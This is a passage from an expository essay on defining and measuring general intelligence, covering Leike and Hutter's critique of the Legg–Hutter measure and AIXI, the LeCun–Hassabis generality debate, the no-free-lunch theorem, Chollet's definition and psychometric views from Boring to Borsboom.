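The choice of machine causes much less trouble in the theory of prediction. Ray Solomonoff's method predicts the next digit of a sequence by considering every program that fits the digits so far and giving shorter programs more weight. If a program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Switching machines changes that limit only by a constant, so the errors eventually stop on any machine. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists therefore treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

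Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that agents have no such protection. A predictor that guesses wrongly still sees the correct digit and can learn from it, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never discover that another action would have been better.

Their main construction is the dogmatic prior, where a prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with. For any policy, or rule for acting, that a computer can follow, such as never doing anything, one can build a machine that puts great weight on a particular environment. This environment seems normal while the agent obeys the policy but gives no reward forever after the first departure from it. As long as AIXI obeys, the environment produces the same observations as the normal ones, so its probability never falls, and AIXI could find out whether it is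 in this environment only by disobeying.

Suppose AIXI gives the punishing environment a probability of 10/11 and all the normal environments together 1/11. Even if disobeying would earn the maximum reward of 1 in every normal environment, its expected reward is only 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI will keep doing nothing as long as the expected reward for doing nothing is higher. In a game that rewards each correct prediction of a binary digit, AIXI could stick to a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

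AIXI is therefore guaranteed the highest universal intelligence only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. With a suitably different machine, it will imitate a policy that scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Changing the measure instead of AIXI can also give it a low score. For example, an environment could give zero reward forever if an agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever if it is any other. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also proved that any policy a computer can follow, even one of never doing anything, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine.

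In the example of the three children, Juma came last however an interpreter weighted the two tests. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent comes last under every weighting when the tests include all computable environments, because whenever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards what the first would do and punishes what the second would do. Legg and Hutter included every computable environment to avoid favouring any culture or species, but that set also contains environments perfectly suited to defeating any given agent.

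Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". This is the most damaging criticism of the definition, which Hutter helped to write. "Subjective" here means that an agent's score depends on the choice of machine. Once someone has chosen the machine, each agent's score is a mathematical fact, just as each child's rank is a fact once an interpreter has chosen the tests. But whoever chooses the machine is acting as an interpreter.

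The theorems prove that bad machines exist, but not that the machines a computer scientist would naturally pick lead to very different scores. Most attempts to save the measure rely on what the theorems leave open. Another approach is to make AIXI explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts on it for a while. Leike and Hutter describe another exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the machine. But it has to try actions that it knows are probably very damaging, and an agent could meet the same standard by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference. Exploration also doesn't change the weights in the formula, so the scores still depend on the machine.

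### The search for a natural machine

A machine that prints a million random digits in response to a single 0 looks contrived, and Müller tried to express that impression mathematically. The contrived machine needs only one extra bit to imitate an ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general hard to imitate. Müller therefore considered a random walk that starts at one machine, feeds it random bits and moves to whichever machine those bits make it imitate. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that value would measure how natural the machine was.

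Müller proved that the walk between machines never settles down. In an endless chain of machines, each leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can follow the chain forever without returning. It does settle within certain smaller sets of machines, but somebody has to choose the set. Müller also argues that no other method can fully succeed. A physicist who encodes the state of a gas as a string of digits can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and neither code is mathematically the right one. Switching codes turns any suitable set of machines into another equally suitable one.

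This argument rules out a unique natural machine, but a measure of intelligence could allow some variation. Two sensible codes for a gas are easy to translate into each other, and two sensible machines might rank most agents alike. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that short translators let the chosen machine and a standard machine imitate each other, but point out that someone must then choose the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that a limit on translator length might not exclude the simplest dogmas. If AIXI is to obey the dogma whenever it expects a reward above 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs at most four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" takes few bits to describe.

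Other proposals narrow the choice of machine but don't settle it. As *From Grind to Grasp* recounts, Peter Sunehag and Hutter start with one machine and construct better ones, on which the most useful programs are short. Someone must still choose the first machine and judge which programs are useful. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial condition, that a class of machines suited to induction must not allow arbitrary weights.

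### A working test

Legg and Veness took the practical approach of picking a simple machine and checking whether the results made sense. They used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random symbols. Their software generates programs at random and treats each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight and nobody has to calculate *K*. An agent's score is its average reward. The software runs each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

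Most of the agents faced 10,000 sampled environments in each test. With 100,000 steps per environment, they ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by a program that tracks only the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning algorithm, and a computable approximation of AIXI, which scored highest. The approximation of AIXI ranked lower with fewer steps because it learned slowly. Legg and Veness then varied the number of symbols on the machine's tape and swapped the positions of the observation and the reward, and the results stayed qualitatively the same.

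This shows that the measure can lead to a usable test and that small changes to one machine need not change its results much, but not that very different machines would give similar results. Legg and Veness expect a machine resembling the programming language Lisp to favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog to favour logical rules, and they describe their result as a single data point. They also relied on human judgement to assess the test, counting its ranking of algorithms as sensible because it matched what they already thought of them. That standard may be good enough for comparing learning algorithms, but it is circular as a basis for claiming that intelligence is independent of human standards.

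Another way to reduce the dependence is to choose problems on which different machines are likely to agree. In the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which Legg and Hutter discuss, people or programs continue series such as a, d, g, j. The test uses only questions where one answer fits a much simpler pattern than any alternative, so a modest change of machine is unlikely to change the correct answer. This makes the test narrower, because the test-taker never has to act or explore, and Leike and Hutter's difficulties arise in exploration.

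### Environments as voters

Alexander drops the numerical score and asks only which of two agents is more intelligent. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, however large the lead. In the example with two environments, A and B would get one vote each.

Alexander wants a unanimous vote among the environments to be decisive, and wants the collective preference between two options to depend only on how the voters rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if the number of voters is finite, any rule that meets these conditions gives one voter complete control. A single environment would then decide every comparison, and it would be a poor measure of intelligence. For any deterministic agent, another agent could repeat the same list of actions, ignoring everything it observed, and earn the same reward in that environment.

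With infinitely many environments, the conditions can be satisfied by rules in which no single environment determines every comparison. These rules use an ultrafilter, which specifies which collections of environments count as a winning majority. Mathematicians have proved that suitable ultrafilters exist but that no one can construct one explicitly, so Alexander's comparisons cannot serve as a test.

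Some theorems about these comparisons do hold for every choice of ultrafilter. If A is more intelligent than B and B than C, then A is more intelligent than C. Alexander also considers a "team" of two agents that acts like one member when the first observation is an even number and like the other when it is odd. If each member is more intelligent than its counterpart in a rival team, the team is more intelligent too. Less plausibly, the team is always exactly as intelligent as one of its members, so an agent gains nothing by combining two sets of strengths as such a team does. Alexander admits that the comparisons treat intelligence as more monolithic than it probably is.

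The ranking of two agents can depend on which ultrafilter or list of environments is chosen. Alexander regards this as an advantage, because each choice might represent a different type of intelligence, and he thinks a definition should leave arbitrary choices open instead of hiding them. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) similarly treats Legg and Hutter's formula as one member of a family that allows any set of weights. Both approaches let researchers ask which facts about intelligence hold under every choice. But they give up the single scale that Legg and Hutter wanted, and are close to Curry's position, except that intelligence is relative to a mathematical parameter instead of a person such as an uncle or a teacher.

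### Bennett's objective bound

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that no claim about the performance of software alone can be objective, because what a program does depends on the machine that interprets it. Bennett criticizes the habit of treating an intelligent program as separate from its hardware, and compares it to Descartes's separation of mind and body.

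This diagnosis fits only some of Leike and Hutter's results. AIXI behaves differently when they give it a different machine, as Bennett's account would suggest. But when they change only the measure, AIXI behaves exactly as before and its score still drops to the bottom. The problem in that case is how much weight the measure gives each environment, and it would remain even if nobody distinguished software from hardware.

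Bennett's alternative describes mind, body and surroundings as parts of one system. Like the AI researcher François Chollet, Bennett connects intelligence with generalising efficiently from experience. Bennett judges rules by their weakness, meaning how much they permit, instead of their simplicity, which depends on how someone writes them down. For example, a learner considering the numbers from 1 to 100 might know that 4 and 8 are acceptable and 5 is not. "Even" and "multiple of four" both fit these examples, but Bennett's principle favours "even" because it is weaker, permitting 50 numbers rather than 25.

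Bennett, citing an earlier proof, argues that the weakest correct rule is the most likely to apply to further cases if all tasks are equally likely. Bennett uses this to derive an upper limit on intelligent behaviour, defined without a reference machine. The limit concerns how well any system could generalise and does not rank existing agents. Bennett also accepts that no real system can reach it, because doing so may require an unlimited vocabulary (the set of distinctions a system can make).

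Bennett defends equal probabilities by arguing that unequal ones would imply that the environment prefers some goals. But weighting all tasks equally is also a choice. Animals and people meet some tasks far more often than others, and a system that does well at the common ones may be more intelligent in any sense that matters to its success. Which rule counts as weakest also depends on the vocabulary. If the learner in the example can also express the rule "anything except 5", that rule permits 99 numbers and replaces "even" as the weakest one that fits. For any system that engineers could build, somebody would have to decide which distinctions the vocabulary includes.

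## The view that nothing is generally intelligent

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence over every computable environment, but did not know how well people would score. LeCun and his co-authors think people could handle very little of such a range. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way" and that universal generality is a myth in practice. They object to the word "general" and to treating the human mind as the model of generality, but they don't deny that people are intelligent or that machines could surpass them.

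### Human specialisation

People who call humans generally intelligent may mean that an ordinary educated adult can plan, walk, recognise objects and think abstractly. They may also mean that humans can train for almost any occupation, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both claims circular, because in each the standard of generality is the range of things humans do, and humans are bound to meet that standard.

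Goldfeder and colleagues add that people misjudge which tasks are hard. Almost everyone finds walking easy and chess difficult, yet computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well. This is known as Moravec's paradox. They attribute it to evolution, which shaped humans to move around rather than to play board games.

Chess is also their main example of judging by human standards. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player in history, but a programmer can now fairly easily write a program that beats him. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. The Decoder reports that LeCun, on the podcast, attributed this human weakness to the brain's limited speed and memory. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so the next four moves, two by each player, can be played in about 1.5 million ways.

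The example shows that "good at chess" is a comparison, like "tall", but it shows much less about generality. An Olympic decathlete would lose to a specialist in nearly all ten events, but is still a versatile athlete. If a general intelligence had to be the best at every task, nothing would qualify, and LeCun's conclusion would follow from the definition alone.

LeCun's argument about blind spots is harder to answer. *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) describes a 2024 lecture in which he remarked that the problems people can imagine are just the problems they can imagine. This is a tautology, but it points to a sampling problem. People who list problems to see how many they can solve will mostly list the kinds that human minds deal with, and may conclude that there are no others.

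Human limits are real, but Goldfeder and colleagues go too far when they say that people cannot perceive them, because people do find some of their blind spots. Biologists discovered that bats navigate by echoes, and psychologists have documented systematic errors in human judgement. Anyone can describe the task of memorising a million random digits and know that they could not do it.

None of this counts against the g factor, which describes correlations between abilities and not the range of tasks that people can do.

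### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from, but his claim was about what the system's architecture could learn in principle. He wrote that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He said such an architecture can learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". A month later he said that the AI systems of the day were "nowhere near" AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported.

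Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program if given enough memory, but they think it would not matter if they were, because real brains have limited time, memory and attention. The memory limit alone is severe. Suppose a task is to sort objects into two groups by ten yes-or-no features. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible objects, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them. A device with 1,000 bits of memory has only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so it can represent at most one in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million, of those ways. With twenty features, the fraction is vanishingly small.

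Turing-completeness is also a poor measure of intelligence because very simple systems have it. BF, the eight-symbol language that Legg and Veness used for their test, is Turing-complete. So is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. If Turing-completeness made something generally intelligent, a large enough grid would be as general as a human. The AI systems that Hassabis had in mind may not even be Turing-complete. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models, are not Turing-complete because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Adding an external memory could remove that limit without making the network any better at reasoning.

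Being able to run any program also doesn't make a system able to learn any task. Suppose a learner follows a program to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. Someone can write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the opposite of its prediction. The resulting string is computable, yet the learner gets every digit wrong, no matter how much time, memory and data it has. The same method works against any such learner, so none can learn to predict every computable string from examples.

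Hassabis may have meant something weaker, that the system could learn any given computable task with the right training. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* similarly says that humans can learn anything, but not everything. This claim is more believable, but an ordinary computer with enough memory also meets the standard if installing a program counts as training. To exclude the computer, Hassabis would have to say how much of the work the learner must do for itself, which the theory of Turing machines doesn't specify.

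Goldfeder and colleagues' answer has a similar weakness. If any finite system can handle only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible problems, then a flatworm and a physicist both score almost exactly zero. This measure makes all finite systems equally narrow, just as using Turing-completeness as the measure makes nearly all programmable systems equally general. Neither measure explains why people can learn so much more than flatworms.

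Hassabis had a better argument from human achievements. He found it amazing that humans invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Natural selection cannot have directly favoured skill at algebra or aircraft design, so human learning must extend well beyond the tasks that shaped it. LeCun could reply that people can learn these games and sciences because they invented ones that suit human minds. That may be true of chess, but whether an aircraft design will fly does not depend on what suits human minds.

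### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue mathematically that any definition of AGI that covers every computable task conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. For learning from examples, the theorem means that all learning methods have the same average accuracy on unseen cases when every possible problem is weighted equally.

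The smallest interesting case takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose a learner must work out which of three mushrooms are edible. Each mushroom is either edible or not, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions from mushrooms to answers. The learner finds out that the first is edible and the second is not. Just two of the eight functions fit:

- edible, not edible, edible
- edible, not edible, not edible

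The two functions give different answers for the third mushroom, so whatever the learner guesses is right for exactly one of them. The same is true for the other three pairs of results it could have seen for the first two mushrooms. Every learner is therefore right about the third mushroom for exactly four of the eight functions, an average accuracy of 50%.

The proof works for any number of mushrooms. For each unseen mushroom, the functions that fit the evidence can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in their answer for that mushroom, and any guess is right for one of the two. The result applies even to a perverse learner that sees two edible mushrooms and concludes that the third must be poisonous.

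The argument depends on giving the eight functions equal weight. If there were a thousand mushrooms and a learner found that the first 999 were edible, two functions would still fit, one for each answer about the last mushroom. With equal weights, the chance that it is edible would still be 50%. Weighting all functions equally amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides each answer separately, so past cases can't help anyone predict new ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, make this their main criticism of the claim that all learning methods are equivalent.

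A different weighting gives a different result. Suppose that mushrooms growing together often belong to one species. The two functions that give all three mushrooms the same answer might then have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six 1/12 each. After two edible mushrooms, the chance that the third is edible is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

The first two mushrooms match two-thirds of the time. When they do, a learner that expects the third to match them is right three-quarters of the time. When the first two differ, it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, while the perverse learner's is 1/3.

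Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers a learning method must justify the belief that the world suits it, and that as many ways of weighting the possible problems favour one method as favour its rival. He did not claim that all methods perform equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument counts all weightings equally, just as he had earlier counted all problems equally, and that Wolpert must justify that assumption himself. Nobody has shown that all possible learning problems are equally probable, or even that they have probabilities.

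A weaker result holds even without weighting all problems equally. For any method that learns from data alone, there is a situation in which it fails and another method succeeds. Every such learner must therefore have some built-in expectations, and some situations won't match them. This rules out a universal learner, as Hassabis had already conceded, but a learner could still succeed at most of the problems that actually occur.

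Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, they say, the share for each task approaches zero. But that assumes every task needs its own share. A child who learns to read can use the skill for recipes, contracts and novels without relearning it each time. How thinly a learner has to spread its energy therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common.

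### Structure in real problems

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems have a lot in common. They begin with compression, which works on answers that follow a pattern but hardly ever on random ones. They trained neural networks on tables of data and on photographs, then used the networks to compress the correct labels. On most of the tables and both sets of photographs, the labels took up much less space than random labels would.

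Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a network designed for one kind of problem could learn another. Convolutional networks are designed for images, in which neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. They turned tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and advertisement clicks into small pictures, with one pixel for each column. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures had no special connection, but the networks still predicted the answers well. Goldblum and colleagues attribute almost all of this success to the networks' bias towards simple patterns.

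They found a similar preference in language models. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained models with random settings produced simple, repetitive sequences more often than complicated ones. The preference resembles the weighting that Legg and Hutter chose for their measure, but it is an observed behavior of existing networks.

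Engineers often choose a different model for each problem, but Goldblum and colleagues argue that a single learner could still be enough, because a program can make that choice too. They calculate that it could pick the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 examples, and that the chosen model's accuracy on new cases would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result. They also combined a small image network, which did better with little data, and a large one, which did better with a lot. With a penalty for relying on the large network, the combination worked well with either amount of data.

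These results are a strong answer to the argument that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, each problem needs its own specialist, but they answer LeCun's point about blind spots less well, because people collected all the data. Researchers record flight delays and photographs because they can make sense of them, so the world may contain many problems that have no simple patterns and that nobody puts into a data set.

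The experiment with tables also shows that a learning method can be more general than anything it produces. The researchers trained a separate network on each table, so a network trained on flight delays learned nothing about advertisements. Hassabis was talking about the generality of an architecture, while Goldfeder and colleagues are mostly talking about trained systems. They warn that training one system on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for its capacity.

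Their favourite example is AlphaFold, a system built to predict the shapes of proteins, which greatly improved on earlier methods in 2021. They argue that a system asked to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would not match a protein specialist, unless it contained specialised parts of its own. This exception makes the claim very hard to test, because if a broad system did match the specialist, they could say that it must have specialised internally. A system with specialised parts can also still be general, just as a general hospital has separate departments for hearts and bones.

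### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet agrees with LeCun that human abilities have limits, but he still uses the word "general", treating generality as a matter of degree. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. In his view, skill is only a product of intelligence. With unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, engineers can make a system highly skilled at a task even if it can barely cope with anything new.

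Suppose two people who have never played cards spend twenty hours learning a card game. Afterwards, one beats a standard opponent 70% of the time and the other 55%. If they began with similar knowledge, the first is more intelligent with respect to games of this kind. A program that reaches 70% after a million hours is just as skilled as the better player but learned far less efficiently. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises the idea as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the learner needed.

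This definition accounts for the ability to learn, which the chess example leaves out. A chess engine outplays Carlsen but cannot learn bridge, which Carlsen could learn in an afternoon. The definition also avoids the problem with Turing machines, because a blank computer has learned nothing if a programmer must supply the whole solution.

The definition still needs a scope. Chollet says that intelligence is always tied to one, and concludes that researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence and give the AI starting knowledge similar to a human's. Goldfeder and colleagues, who call his definition the closest to their own, object to both the human benchmark and the word "general". They see a contradiction in his statement that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. The statement is consistent in ordinary English, where "general" can describe something broad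 that still has limits, as in "general practitioner" or "general store".

Measuring prior knowledge is a more serious difficulty. Comparing the efficiency of a newborn child and a language model requires a common unit for the great deal that the child has received from evolution and the model from its training text. Chollet uses the length of computer programs, as Legg and Hutter do, so his measure also depends to some extent on the choice of reference machine. The problem is smaller when two learners start from nearly the same knowledge, which is the kind of comparison he recommends.

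Efficient learning may also be only one part of intelligence. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that such learning is one way intelligence shows itself. An experienced judge who reasons well but has become slow to learn new skills would count as less intelligent on Chollet's definition, and many people would disagree.

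### Generality relative to a mix of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) formally defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. To qualify, an agent must satisfy nine conditions, such as succeeding on a large enough share of the tasks, benefiting from earlier experience and withstanding small changes to a task. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI is undefined, rather than false, if it leaves out the mix of tasks.

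The theorem about relativity adds little to the definition, which already contains this conclusion. Majumdar proves that an agent can be an AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another by using one mix that contains only a task the agent does well and another that contains only a task it does badly. A pocket calculator could likewise satisfy the condition of breadth if addition were the only task, so the condition measures breadth only when the mix itself is broad.

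A second theorem concerns changes to the mix of tasks. According to Majumdar's abstract, "arbitrarily small" changes can destroy an agent's status as an AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. Suppose an agent must succeed on 95% of tasks and currently succeeds on all of them. It would fail the test only if tasks it cannot do came to make up more than 5% of the mix. A tiny change is enough only for an agent that is already close to the limit.

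The theorem against universal robustness is wrong as stated. Under the theorem, an agent fails the robustness condition if a disturbance harms its performance on any nonzero share of tasks. But the condition allows some harm. If the agent may get worse on up to 10% of tasks and the disturbance harms its performance on 1%, it meets the condition. The proof works only if the definition allows no harm.

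Another theorem is that an agent's lowest average across all mixes of a finite set of tasks equals its score on its worst task. If it scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on three tasks, a mix made up entirely of the third gives 0.2. This doesn't rule out an agent that is general on every mix, since one that scored at least 0.8 on all three tasks would average at least 0.8 on any mix of them. Relativity therefore matters most for agents with uneven abilities. Every agent is certain to have a task that defeats it only when the family of tasks includes every computable one, as Leike and Hutter's results imply.

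Finally, Majumdar argues that no program can reliably determine whether an agent is an AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. One reason is that some programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Majumdar's agents have limited time and memory, so the theorem probably does not apply to them. A tester could run an agent on a finite list of tasks, with a fixed time limit, and count its successes. Even if the theorem did apply, it would rule out only a method that works for every agent, and researchers could still determine whether a particular agent is an AGI.

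The main idea can be right even though these theorems do little to support it. A learner has to be general over some range of tasks, and speakers often leave the range unstated. But this doesn't make generality a human construct. No observer chose the mix of problems an animal meets during its life, and how much of that mix it can learn to handle is a mind-independent fact. Human interests affect the choice of a single mix for comparing a crow, an engineer and a language model, which meet very different problems.

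### Anything important

Goldfeder and colleagues make such a choice when they propose a new goal for AI research. They classify definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or must be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They reject "anything" as impossible and the two categories limited to human abilities as too narrow. Their goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

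SAI has an advantage over a fixed list of skills, because a list can never be complete and engineers can prepare a system for whatever is on it. It also avoids treating human performance as the upper limit, though human abilities still set the minimum, since the system must be able to surpass people at everything they do. LeCun has said elsewhere that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence wherever humans are intelligent. One LessWrong commenter says this would meet most people's definition of AGI, but another sees no reason why it should imply generality.

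Much of the disagreement with Hassabis disappears because SAI doesn't have to be the best at protein folding and laundry at the same time, but it has to be able to become the best at either. A learning process that can turn into any specialist people need is close to what Hassabis calls a general architecture. They still disagree about whether human intelligence is a collection of specialised capabilities, as LeCun and his co-authors describe it. That is a claim about how brains work, and neither the no-free-lunch theorem nor Carlsen's losses to computers can establish it.

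The other difficulty is the word "useful". Goldfeder and colleagues use it to rule out endless pointless tasks, such as memorising random tables. They acknowledge that they don't define usefulness or say how to decide which tasks are important. They mention economic value and social agreement as options, and say the choice hardly affects their argument.

When two systems are quick at learning different things, their ranking on the measure proposed by LeCun and his co-authors depends on how much each kind of task counts. In both of the options they mention, people decide that. They criticise others for treating human abilities as the standard of generality, but their own standard depends on human interests, much as intelligence does in Curry's account. They could avoid this by counting a task as useful when it helps the system achieve its own goals, whatever people want, but engineers would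 then have little reason to pursue SAI.

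## Whether tests detect intelligence or define it

LeCun and his co-authors leave open which tasks a measure of intelligence should include. One way to settle this is to define intelligence as what intelligence tests test, as the psychologist Edwin Boring did in 1923 in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*.

Boring meant this as a provisional definition. Psychologists had tested American soldiers during the First World War, and the public was alarmed to learn that the average adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Boring thought people were reading too much into the words. Psychologists had begun with only a few observations: people's scores differ, the scores change little when people repeat a test, and a second test ranks people in roughly the same order. Measurable intelligence therefore had to be defined at first as the capacity to do well on the tests, until further observation allowed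 psychologists to extend the definition. He would have preferred a more technical word, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader.

He extended the definition in the same article. Like Spearman, he distinguished a common factor from special abilities. He compared the common factor to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and the special abilities to machines that use the power. To explain why some competent army surgeons had scored badly, he suggested that they had taken longer to learn their profession.

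Boring could not have learned any of this from the definition alone. Most of the tests were also timed, so his comparison of intelligence with power partly describes the tests. In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, Akbay cites Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin's complaint that psychologists defined intelligence by the tests but still treated the scores as measurements of something real in the mind. The complaint applies less to Boring, who said at the outset that his definition was temporary.

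### Operationalism

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a more radical idea, later called operationalism, that a scientific concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. Bridgman worked with pressures so high that existing gauges broke down, and he had to keep finding new ways to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes how this experience made him suspicious of concepts that nobody could measure.

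Bridgman's main example was length. A builder measures a wall with a ruler, but an astronomer works out the distance to the moon from the time light takes to travel there and back. Bridgman held that, strictly, the two methods define two concepts. Scientists may call both "length" for convenience, provided the methods give the same numbers wherever both work. By the same reasoning, the Stanford–Binet and Wechsler IQ tests define two different concepts of intelligence.

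If every set of questions defines its own concept, the number of concepts grows quickly. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, imagine a test with three questions, a, b and c. Questions a and b make up one shorter test, and b and c make up another. On this view, the two shorter tests measure different things, and it makes no sense to ask whether all three questions measure the same ability. Adaptive testing, in which people answer different questions and receive scores on one scale, would make no sense either.

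Operationalism also implies that a test cannot be wrong. Suppose a misprint in the answer key leads examiners to mark ten correct answers wrong. Most people would say that the test now measures intelligence badly, but a strict operationalist has to say that it measures a different concept perfectly. The operationalist can allow for a pupil's bad day by defining the pupil's true score as the average over many imagined sittings. However, Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, points out that every test then measures its own true score, so every test is valid. An operationalist might still prefer the corrected test because it predicts school marks better, which is a good reason to use it but does not show that the test with the misprinted key measured anything incorrectly.

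Bridgman himself later stopped presenting operationalism as a complete theory of meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

### Intelligence as an index

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that Boring's definition, which psychology students learn early on to dismiss as silly, may be right. They base their argument on a theory of how minds develop rather than on what words mean.

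Psychometric models can relate an attribute to test scores in two ways. In a reflective model, the attribute causes the scores. For example, being dominant tends to make people say on a questionnaire that they would make good military leaders. In a formative model, the attribute is a summary of the scores. Socioeconomic status, for instance, combines income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status, but the increase in status does not cause the pay rise.

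Spearman's general ability belongs to a reflective model, in which the ability causes the test scores. If mutualism is correct, the tests correlate because abilities help one another grow, and no single ability causes the scores. The *g* factor is then a formative index, a summary of the scores, like the Dow Jones average of share prices or an index of physical health. Van der Maas and colleagues conclude that it would be pointless to look for a gene or brain area for *g*, just as there are no genes for health in general and health has no location in the body. Working memory and other components could still have a definite basis in the brain.

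This position avoids some of the problems with operationalism. It concerns only intelligence, it would be false if researchers found a common cause, and it allows psychologists to improve an index by making it predict better. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that the choice of subtests is a practical one and may change with what a society values. They suggest that an index could even include the number of books a person owns.

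The suggestion about books shows a weakness in choosing subtests by their predictive value. Books at home may well help to predict school results, but few people would say that a child became more intelligent as soon as new books arrived. Parental income might also improve the prediction. Deciding what belongs in an index of intelligence therefore requires some other criterion, which the tests cannot supply.

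The comparison with health has a similar problem. Doctors would call a health index that left out kidney function a poor one, because they have some idea of what health is apart from any index. Health may therefore be a summary of many things without being defined by a particular index. Intelligence could likewise be formative, meaning a summary of many abilities, even if Boring was wrong to define it as what the tests measure.

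### The realist theory of validity

In *The Concept of Validity*, the psychologists Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give a realist account of test validity. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. One of the three also helped to write the defence of Boring's definition.

The two positions are compatible. IQ tests are valid measures of a single general ability if it causes differences in scores, but they cannot measure it if it doesn't exist, however useful the scores are. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore question whether "measurement" is the right word for an index.

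On the realist account, correlation is not enough for validity. Among primary school children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Measuring their feet is still not a vocabulary test, because knowing more words does not make feet grow. Many psychologists have instead followed Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who proposed in 1955 that a test is valid if its relations to other tests match those described by a theory. Borsboom objects that this definition does not require the attribute to exist. He also distinguishes validity, a property of a test, from validation, the research into whether a test has that property.

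The account seems too broad in one respect. Poor eyesight can lower a person's score on a printed reasoning test, and eyesight exists, so the test would satisfy both conditions as a test of eyesight. The same applies to the patience that Block and Dworkin worried about. The account needs a further condition limiting how far a score may depend on other things. However, Borsboom and colleagues usefully advise researchers to study the processes by which an attribute affects scores, instead of collecting more correlations with other attributes. Researchers have yet to identify such a process for a single general ability.

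### Adding or dropping a subtest

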